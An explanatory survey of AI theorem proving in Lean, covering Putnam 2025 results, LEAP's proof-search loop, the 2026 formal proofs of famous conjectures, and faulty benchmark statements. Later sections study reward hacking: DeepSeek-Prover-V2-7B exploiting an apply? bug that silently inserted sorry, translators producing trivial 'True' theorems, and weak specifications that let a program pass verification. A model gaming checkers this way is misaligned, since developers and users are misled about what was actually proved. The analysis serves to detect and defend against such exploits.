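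Both designs benefit from proving a theorem in short pieces, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does with its subgoals. A model never trained on proof rewards can also work this way.

### The Putnam competition of December 2025

The next major test was the 2025 Putnam competition, whose twelve problems are worth 120 points. The best student scored 110, and the median was 2. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on Lean versions of the problems and compared the scores with other developers' published results. ByteDance published its own result for Seed-Prover 1.5, a new version of its prover.

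| System | Type | Solved | Budget | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | trained prover alone | 0 | 128 attempts per problem | Kung and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general model alone | 0 | 128 attempts per problem | Kung and colleagues |
| Hilbert | general model with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4 | two runs, up to seven days each | Kung and colleagues |
| Aristotle | general model with trained prover | 9 | two runs | Kung and colleagues |
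| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained prover that uses tools | 11 | nine hours | ByteDance |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | general model that uses tools | 12 | 3,889 minutes in total | Numina |
| Axiom's system | agent | 12 | 2,682 minutes in total | Axiom |
| LEAP | general model that uses tools | 12 | two runs, 822 minutes in total | Kung and colleagues |

Seed-Prover 1.5 is the strongest evidence for continued training on proof rewards. ByteDance let the model run Lean and other tools while writing a proof, and used reinforcement learning to reward it when the final proof passed, so the model could learn when to test a lemma and what to do after an error. ByteDance says it solves 88% of PutnamBench, compared with just over half for the first version. But the new version also has a better way of dividing up problems at test time, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

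The three perfect scores are hard to rank because, as Kung and colleagues point out, the systems use different models and settings, so there is no controlled comparison. Problem A5 alone took Numina's agent 34 hours, more than half of its total time, while LEAP solved it in about two. LEAP also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, by which time people had published solutions. The model failed in all 128 direct attempts at each problem, so it could not have been reciting memorised Lean proofs, but it might have seen some of the ideas in ordinary language.

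Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solves about 90% of miniF2F, but it solved none of these problems, and neither did a much larger general model. The procedure around the model separated the systems that solved any problems from those that solved none. Every system that solved at least one could break a theorem into parts and respond to errors.

### A general model in a loop with Lean

LEAP, which comes mainly from Google, uses only general language models, with no fine-tuning for Lean. It first tries to prove a theorem directly. The model writes an argument in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and revises the code when Lean reports errors. It can use a search tool to look up results in Mathlib.

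If that fails, the model writes a plan that proposes several lemmas, then a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from them. The keyword `sorry` may appear only in the lemmas. Once Lean accepts the sketch, the lemmas become new goals, and LEAP handles each the same way. LEAP uses these sketches only to find the proof at hand, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used them to produce training data.

LEAP records its progress in a graph of goals and sketches. As in AlphaProof's search tree, a goal needs only one successful sketch, but a sketch needs proofs of all its lemmas. Suppose one sketch needs lemmas A and B, and another needs B and C. If LEAP has proved B but keeps failing to prove A, it can switch to the second sketch, where only C remains. It rejects any addition that would create a loop in the graph, since otherwise the proof of A could depend on B while the proof of B depended on A.

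Kung and colleagues also had Lean experts formalise 60 Olympiad-style problems by hand, 30 basic and 30 advanced. This table shows the results as numbers of problems solved, converted from the percentages they reported.

| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 attempts | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Hilbert | 11 | 2 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 |
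| Aristotle | 23 | 6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 |

With Gemini as the model for both, LEAP solved 42 problems and Numina's agent solved 20, so the design of the loop matters a lot. The model matters too, because Numina's agent solved 36 with Claude. The comparison between loops is imperfect, though, because Numina built its agent around Claude, and Kung and colleagues adapted it to Gemini themselves.

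LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in both sets. It solved only 2 of the 14 geometry problems, which are awkward to express in Lean, and 2 of the 8 advanced combinatorics problems.

#### Is writing Lean the bottleneck?

Kung and colleagues argue that general models already have the mathematical ability for such problems but can't reliably write long, valid Lean proofs in one attempt. For their best evidence, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct proofs in ordinary language and asked it only to translate them into Lean. It solved 6 basic problems and 1 advanced problem, no more than it had without the proofs. If the model had mainly lacked ideas, the finished proofs should have helped.

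The other half of the argument, that the model could find the mathematics by itself, has less support. The paper cites human experts' scores for ordinary-language proofs by an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 55.2% on the basic set but only 17.6% on the advanced set. LEAP solved 17 of the 30 advanced problems. The paper doesn't show whether this is because LEAP's newer model is much better at mathematics or because the loop helps it find arguments as well as write them down.

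In smaller experiments, Gemini solved 11 basic problems with one first attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 6 in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 with separate attempts and only 2 with revision. Its developers had usually trained it on just one or two rounds of revision, so 20 rounds may have been too different from its training.

The shared graph also helped. When Kung and colleagues replaced it with a tree, whose branches cannot share lemmas, LEAP solved 22 basic and 12 advanced problems instead of 25 and 17. Even the tree version did much better than Hilbert, which combines the same general model with a trained prover.

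Lean's checks don't show whether a plan is useful, so LEAP has a language model review each one. Kung and colleagues tested this on a single problem, Putnam A5. LEAP found a proof in two runs with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal to make a lemma, then folded them back to make a second lemma identical to the original goal. Lean correctly accepted each step, and the agent kept looping until its budget ran out.

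#### What remains for trained provers

LEAP shows that a developer can build a strong prover without doing any proof-reward training of its own. Such training may still have contributed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, may have been trained to write Lean proofs among other tasks. Google has not published how it trained the model.

The two approaches also need very different amounts of computing power. The smaller *Pythagoras-Prover* model can run on modest hardware. An experimental version that refines a whole proof at once, instead of writing it from left to right, is 2.58 times as fast as the ordinary version of the same size, but less accurate. A small prover could still handle routine lemmas inside a larger system, a combination that Kung and colleagues consider promising but did not test.

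### From contest problems to open ones

Contest problems have known solutions, which are usually short. Google DeepMind moved to open problems in 2026 with AlphaProof Nexus, which combines general language models with AlphaProof. George Tsoukalas and colleagues tried it on several hundred problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine.

A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing Lean and reading Lean's output, also solved the same nine problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The elaborate design, with its trained prover, therefore seems to have saved money more than it extended what the system could prove.

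LEAP later solved these nine problems too, starting from the formal statements, without access to the web or earlier proofs. This is further evidence that a specialised prover isn't essential. But the test was easier than the original, as Kung and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they ran LEAP only on problems that another system had already solved. The original search covered the full collection and spent most of its effort on problems it never solved.

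LEAP has also translated existing research from ordinary language into Lean. One example concerns a question by the computer scientist Donald Knuth about dividing the connections of a certain network into three loops that each visit every point once. The argument for one part of the solution fills about 20 pages, which LEAP turned into more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, calls this expansion the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A higher factor means more formalisation work, which people had to do by hand until recently.

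### The large proofs of 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced Lean proofs of three of the most famous statements in mathematics. Lean checks a proof the same way wherever it came from, so its verdict is not evidence of how the models were trained or whether proof rewards helped. Neither company is known to have said whether they helped with any of these results.

#### Fermat's Last Theorem

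Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on one step. Anthropic's project therefore produced a formal version of mathematics that was already known.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes that a solution exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve, a type of curve given by a cubic equation. Wiles's work shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that a very simple kind of modular form must exist, but there is no such form. Each step relies on long research papers, most of which nobody had formalised.

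According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents worked in parallel for eleven days, from 7 to 17 August. They divided the proof into statements on a shared platform and usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. One agent noticed that a lemma labelled as a few days' work required Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. But the estimates were often too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

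People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote none of the mathematics or the other Lean code. The agents built on human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two earlier projects on the theorem.

The proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Comparator and the independent checker nanoda both accepted it. The proof is formally complete, but most of it is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so other mathematicians can't easily reuse it. Anthropic's document is a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. In it, Anthropic credits the platform and the agents' work, not a particular training method.

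#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages. Once they had a proof, another AI model took 17 hours to formalise it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

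In this account, Lean is used after the discovery, whereas AlphaProof runs every tactic in Lean and its proof never exists in any other form. OpenAI needed Lean to convince mathematicians quickly that a long machine-made argument was right, rather than to provide rewards.

The proof also depended heavily on people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a flow that breaks down. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were pursuing the same strategy, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI credits them with proving that result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster's statement seemed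 to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair had done on its models.

Lean's check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. No solution has been officially recognised. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem. OpenAI is not known to have said how it trained the model that found the proof or the one that formalised it.

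#### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the statement:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The two exclusions are the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function is not properly defined.

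On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's tools from calculus does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

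He released code and a four-page note instead of a paper. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already reviewed Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that its final theorem matched that statement exactly. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers then accepted the exported proof. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had only just created one of those checkers, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

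Two mathematicians repeated the checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The five theorems include a generalised hypothesis for a wider family, Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

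The announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge had used, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In December, the same outlet's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called it an internal version. Anthropic is not known to have disclosed whether it trained that version on proof rewards.

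By early December 2026, the proof had passed every mechanical check applied to it, but the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

Mathematicians may take a while to accept the proof, because it is far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concludes that the computer check is the closest thing to confirmation for now. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered parts of the argument, and James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians.

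## What happens when the formal statement does not say what was meant?

Experts have reviewed Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, but few formal statements get that much attention. Harmonic's Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection without human help, and Lean accepted the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that this version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

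Lean worked correctly in this case, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the problem, a valid proof of it may not solve the problem.

### Small mistakes in Lean

Contradictory assumptions make every conclusion provable. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, has an example that began as a sound exercise in number theory. In a certain sequence, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version leaves out the word "positive":

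```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty. For n = 0 the sum is therefore 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption `ha` implies that 0 = 1, so a prover can finish in one line. The intended argument instead counts the strings of n zeros and ones that don't repeat a shorter string, and groups each with its n rotations.

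A translator can also slip the goal in among the assumptions. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, document a case from the Kimina team's translation model. The problem defines S_n as the sum of the first n terms of a sequence, gives the equation 2S_n/n + n = 2a_n + 1, and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it grows by the same amount at every step. The model wrote:

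```lean
theorem case_goal_as_assumption_error (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d)
    (h : ∀ n, 2 * (∑ i in Finset.range n, a i) / n + n = 2 * a n + 1) :
    ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d
```

The assumption `ha` is identical to the conclusion, so the whole proof is `ha`. The sum also runs over terms 0 to n − 1 instead of 1 to n. Without `ha`, this mistake would make the theorem false, because `h` forces the sequence to start −1/2, −1/2, 0, 2/3, which is not arithmetic.

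Another common mistake is choosing the wrong kind of number. A second FormalMath problem compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The correct answer is that N contains M.

```lean
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
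```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. For b = 1, the difference 1 − 4 is 0 instead of −3, so the formula gives 5 instead of 2. N should be {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, but in Lean it is {5, 10, 17, …}. As a result, M contains N, when N should contain M, so the formal theorem is false.

Lean's conventions can also make false claims true. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 to 0 and the square root of a negative number to 0. This is harmless if the statement rules out such inputs. In ordinary mathematics, the equation 1/(x − 2) = 0 has no solution, but in Lean it has one:

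```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / (x - 2) = 0 :=
  ⟨2, by simp⟩
```

Many other faulty statements are true and consistent but require less than the original. Problem 6 of the 1981 Olympiad defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981). The miniF2F version requires only a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1). Sometimes the problem was already wrong before translation. ProverBench, a benchmark from DeepSeek, includes a textbook formula for the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation would be false.

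### How often translations are faithful

Yu and colleagues, who work mainly at Huawei, measured how often translation models produce a usable statement. They counted a statement as usable if it compiled and their scoring method, LeanScorer, accepted it. LeanScorer uses language models to split a problem into assumptions and conclusions and compare each one with the Lean version. The table shows their results with one attempt per problem. Gaokao-Formal is their set of 488 problems from China's university entrance exam.

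| Translator | miniF2F: compiles | miniF2F: compiles and accepted | Gaokao-Formal: compiles | Gaokao-Formal: compiles and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 80% | 41% | 56% | 14% |
| Kimina | 83% | 61% | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 61% | 54% | 36% |
| Mathesis | 92% | 69% | 88% | 45% |
| Mathesis, after further training on proof success | 99% | 79% | 93% | 50% |

On the exam problems, nearly half of the best model's compiling translations failed the comparison. The true rate could be higher or lower, because LeanScorer makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues also trained the Mathesis models against a language-model judge, which may raise those models' scores here because the scores also come from a language model.

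Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, had Lean experts judge the translations instead. The experts accepted 88.1% of Kimina's translations and 55.3% of Herald's on the miniF2F test set, with one translation attempt per problem. Both figures are well above LeanScorer's, so a fidelity rate depends a lot on who judges and how strictly.

With 128 attempts per problem, the disagreement went the other way. An automated judge approved Herald's translations for 97.5% of the test problems, while the experts approved them for only 62.7%. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the experts checked only the first translation that compiled, while the judge apparently could choose from all 128. That difference may also explain why the judge's figure was so high. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128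 independent bad ones. A model in training makes far more attempts than that, so it has many more chances to produce a bad translation that the judge accepts.

Less evidence is available for AlphaProof. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists the 100 contest problems they used to benchmark its translator but doesn't give the share translated correctly.

### Errors in the benchmarks

People wrote the statements in miniF2F, and they made many mistakes too. Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 problems with their sources and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove. The original translators had simplified another 88, and 81 more so heavily that the goal changed significantly. Lin and colleagues separately found at least three Olympiad statements in miniF2F that were weaker than the original problem or did not match it.

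A prover's score falls when formal statements are impossible to prove and rises when they are easier than the intended problems. On miniF2F, the simplified statements have the larger effect. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 82.0% of the original test set but 74.2% of the corrected one, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 of the 45 most heavily simplified test problems before the correction and 36 after it. It also solved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible before the correction.

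Ospanov and colleagues then simulated a contest in which the system has to read the problem in English. Kimina's model translated each test problem into Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2 tried to prove the resulting statement. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems. Without credit for heavily simplified problems, the score fell to 49.2%, so more than a third of the accepted proofs would not have counted as contest answers. Many of the simplifications came from miniF2F's English text. With the corrected text, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

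Ammanamanchi and colleagues used software to check 13 versions of five benchmarks for problems such as contradictory assumptions, statements with counterexamples, stray axioms and unguarded division. Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, but 398 are faults that a computer can confirm, for example with a counterexample. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Problems | All findings | Confirmed faults |
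|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, competition version by Ospanov and colleagues | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These numbers are not error rates, since one statement can trigger several checks and the software can't detect most mismatches in meaning. ProverBench has by far the most confirmed faults for its size, and 199 of its 208 come from the check for unsound axioms. If a benchmark file declares a result as an axiom, a prover can cite it instead of proving it.

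The corrected miniF2F still has eight confirmed faults, three of which are statements with counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a proof of every statement in their corrected versions. A provable statement can't have a counterexample, so either the two teams checked different versions of the files or of Mathlib, or one of them made a mistake.

The audit did not cover PutnamBench. To test how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. Neither prover they tested had solved any of the originals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the repaired statements, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

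### How training rewards faulty statements

Expert iteration keeps every proof that Lean accepts, and faulty statements are often easy to prove. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 statements in a training set contain a contradiction that the model always finds. If the model also proves 10% of the other 950, it collects 145 proofs in the first round, and about a third of them come from the 5% of statements that are faulty. Fine-tuning on these proofs teaches the model to look for contradictions first. Looking for contradictions is a legitimate skill, but it doesn't help with sound problems.

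A statement that the model always proves gives GRPO no training signal, but one with a well-hidden contradiction is more troublesome. If the model finds the contradiction in a quarter of its attempts, the statement appears to be a theorem of ideal difficulty and passes the filters that developers use to choose training problems.

The incentive is stronger when the model's reward also depends on statements it writes itself, because it can then succeed by making the task trivial. In Mathesis, for example, Yu and colleagues first trained their translator with GRPO, giving one point if a statement compiled and another if a language-model judge accepted it. They then sent the acceptable statements to a prover and trained the translator to prefer those that the prover could prove. This second stage favors an easy, unfaithful statement over a faithful one that is too hard for the prover, provided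 both get past the judge.

Their translator did sometimes write theorems with nothing to prove. The conclusion was simply `True`, as in this invented example:

```lean
theorem nothing_to_prove (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + 1) : True := by
  trivial
```

LeanScorer occasionally accepted such statements because all the parts of the problem appeared somewhere in the text. Yu and colleagues removed these statements from the final results. Kimina's translator made the same mistake, so training on proof success isn't the only cause.

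In Mathesis, all four provers solved more exam problems from the translator's statements than from human-written ones. The Mathesis prover solved 18.0% with the translator's statements and 13.7% with the human ones. The reason is unclear. Yu and colleagues suggest that the human versions spell out every condition in a style that provers rarely see in training, and that some unfaithful translations may have got past LeanScorer. On miniF2F, the same prover did better with the human statements, solving 69.2% compared with 64.3% for the translator's.

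#### Lemmas

Lemmas that a prover writes for itself are less of a risk if the reward depends only on the original theorem, because a useless lemma then earns nothing. The risk returns when developers also reward or keep the plan. The Chinese company Meituan, which describes its open prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), keeps a proof sketch for training if the sketch compiles with `sorry` in its lemmas and leaves the main theorem unchanged. By that rule, this sketch would qualify:

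```lean
lemma helper (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry

theorem main_claim (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := helper n
```

The lemma repeats the theorem, so no progress has been made. The sketch can't produce a false result, because a prover must still prove the lemma, but a model trained on many such sketches would learn little about dividing up a problem.

#### Self-play

Self-play provers invent their own theorems, so they need a way to avoid trivial ones. In STP, which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, a language model both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), STP trains the conjecturer to write theorems that the current prover can barely prove. This discourages trivial conjectures, which the prover always proves, and false ones, which it never proves. *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper about another prover,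 adds that STP keeps training on its original theorems alongside the new ones, which should keep it from drifting too far from human mathematics.

These measures control difficulty but not whether a theorem is worth proving. A conjecture whose assumptions contradict each other can also be barely provable if the contradiction is well hidden. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics even when STP starts from varied examples, and that training can become unstable because the data keeps changing.

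### What the defences catch and miss

AlphaProof and the first DeepSeek-Prover both tried to prove the negation of their training statements, and DeepSeek-Prover also tried to derive False from their assumptions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software warns about risky operations such as division and subtraction. The table shows how these tests would handle the faulty statements above, assuming the prover finds every proof that exists.

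| Faulty statement | Proving the negation | Deriving False from the assumptions | Warning about risky operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor sum that includes n = 0 | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| Goal among the assumptions | misses it | catches this case, but not most | warns only about the division |
| Subtraction that stops at 0 | catches it | misses it | catches it |
| 1/(x − 2) = 0 has a solution | misses it | misses it | catches it |
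| Rule for f instead of f(4, 1981) | misses it | misses it | misses the real fault |

The fault in the last row is the hardest for software to detect because the statement is true, consistent and free of tricks. The only way to find it is to compare the statement with the original problem. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) recommends that benchmarks include a formal proof of every statement, since trying to write one exposes mistakes. That works for impossible statements, but it doesn't expose a simplified statement, which is only easier to prove.

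#### Model judges

Language models can compare the meaning of a problem with that of its formal version. Yu and colleagues tested them on exam problems that people had labelled. An ordinary model judge accepted every faithful translation, but 27% of the translations it accepted were unfaithful. LeanScorer reduced this share to 6% but rejected 11% of the faithful translations.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a harder set of 92 problems and asked about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. It did better when the Lean version left out part of the original than when the Lean version encoded something different.

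False alarms matter less in training than in an audit. A developer with millions of translations can throw away some good ones without much loss, while someone repairing a benchmark has to check every alarm by hand. In training, the faults that the judge misses do more harm, especially if a model can learn to produce more of them.

#### Human review

Expert review is the most trusted defence but also the slowest, and nobody could apply it to all 80 million of AlphaProof's training statements. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) used it to build a benchmark of university mathematics. A language model drafted each Lean statement and corrected it until it compiled. Another model and a domain expert then checked whether the statement matched the original problem, and a second expert gave the final approval. They formalised 298 of their 321 problems this way and postponed the other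 23 because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions.

The division of labour between models and Lean was deliberate. When Yuan and colleagues tested models on misleading code snippets that Lean accepts, the models could often explain what the snippets meant but wrongly predicted that they would not compile.

Experts auditing formal statements also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a textbook exercise about linear maps as faulty because the Lean version doesn't require the vector space V to be finite-dimensional, a condition they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the kernel of a map T only at 0 and has the same image under T as the whole space. Such a subspace exists in any dimension, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the kernel has both properties. The Lean version is therefore true, and since it is more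 general than the exercise, a proof of it also solves the exercise.

#### Checking that the statement stays the same

Meituan's software checks that a prover has not changed the theorem while writing a proof. It converts the given statement and the submitted code into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, and requires the theorem to match. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes this check and a test of whether translations are faithful as a way to "eliminate reward hacking issues".

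The syntax-tree check compares one formal text with another. It catches changes to the given statement, but if that statement was already wrong, a proof of it still passes. The only safeguard against a wrong translation is the other test, where a language model compares the formal statement with the original problem. That model can make the same kinds of mistakes as other model judges.

### Verified programs

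Lean can also check proofs about software. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do, and a weak specification is as much of a problem as a weak theorem. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks only for a proof that the output is in order:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List ℕ) :
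    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

Suppose the specification for a program that sorts numbers requires only that the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list is always in order. A better specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A model that earns rewards for verified programs, and writes both the program and the specification, could learn to leave that requirement out.

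A test of lean-zip, a much larger program, found problems that its proofs did not cover. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a library for compressing and unpacking files. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. This theorem alone would also hold for a library that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip's proofs also cover parts of the compression method.

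The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was correct. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual or damaged inputs. In about 106 million runs over 19 hours, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

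One fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte ZIP file can list its contents as several exabytes of data. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, which crashed the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs rely on when they run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write past the end of them.

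Neither fault contradicts lean-zip's theorems. The blog post compares them with the findings of an earlier study of CompCert, a verified compiler. Testers found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it would not reveal that a library met its specification without compressing anything.

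## Can a false proof get past the checker?

Even when the formal statement is right, a model can be rewarded for an invalid proof if the checking software accepts it. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in 2025 through a fault outside Lean's kernel. In 2026, people found faults in the kernel as well, some with the help of language models. Both Lean and an independent checker accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture, which used one of these kernel faults and an unrelated bug in the other checker.

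### DeepSeek's false proofs

On 30 April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper were false. Niels Voss recalls this in a history of such incidents, which he posted in the Lean forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025).

The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current goal. People normally use it for suggestions while writing a proof. If the search fails, the goal is still open and Lean should report that. In Lean 4.9.0, however, `apply?` sometimes closed the goal with `sorry` without warning. The file then compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`, so a script that checked only those two things counted the theorem as proved.

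The kernel worked correctly, because Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom and the kernel accepts proofs that rest on axioms. Voss points out that an axiom audit would have exposed the gap. Some forum users thought that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, a tool that reruns the kernel on the contents of a compiled file. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, replied that this would not have been enough, since lean4checker doesn't check whether the file contains the theorem.

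DeepSeek's technical report describes the bug, according to Vamshi and Yang. It says that the 7B model occasionally exploited it on PutnamBench, in proofs that combined `apply?` with certain library lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The 13 problems that only the 7B model seemed to solve are therefore no longer good evidence that it learned something the 671B model didn't.

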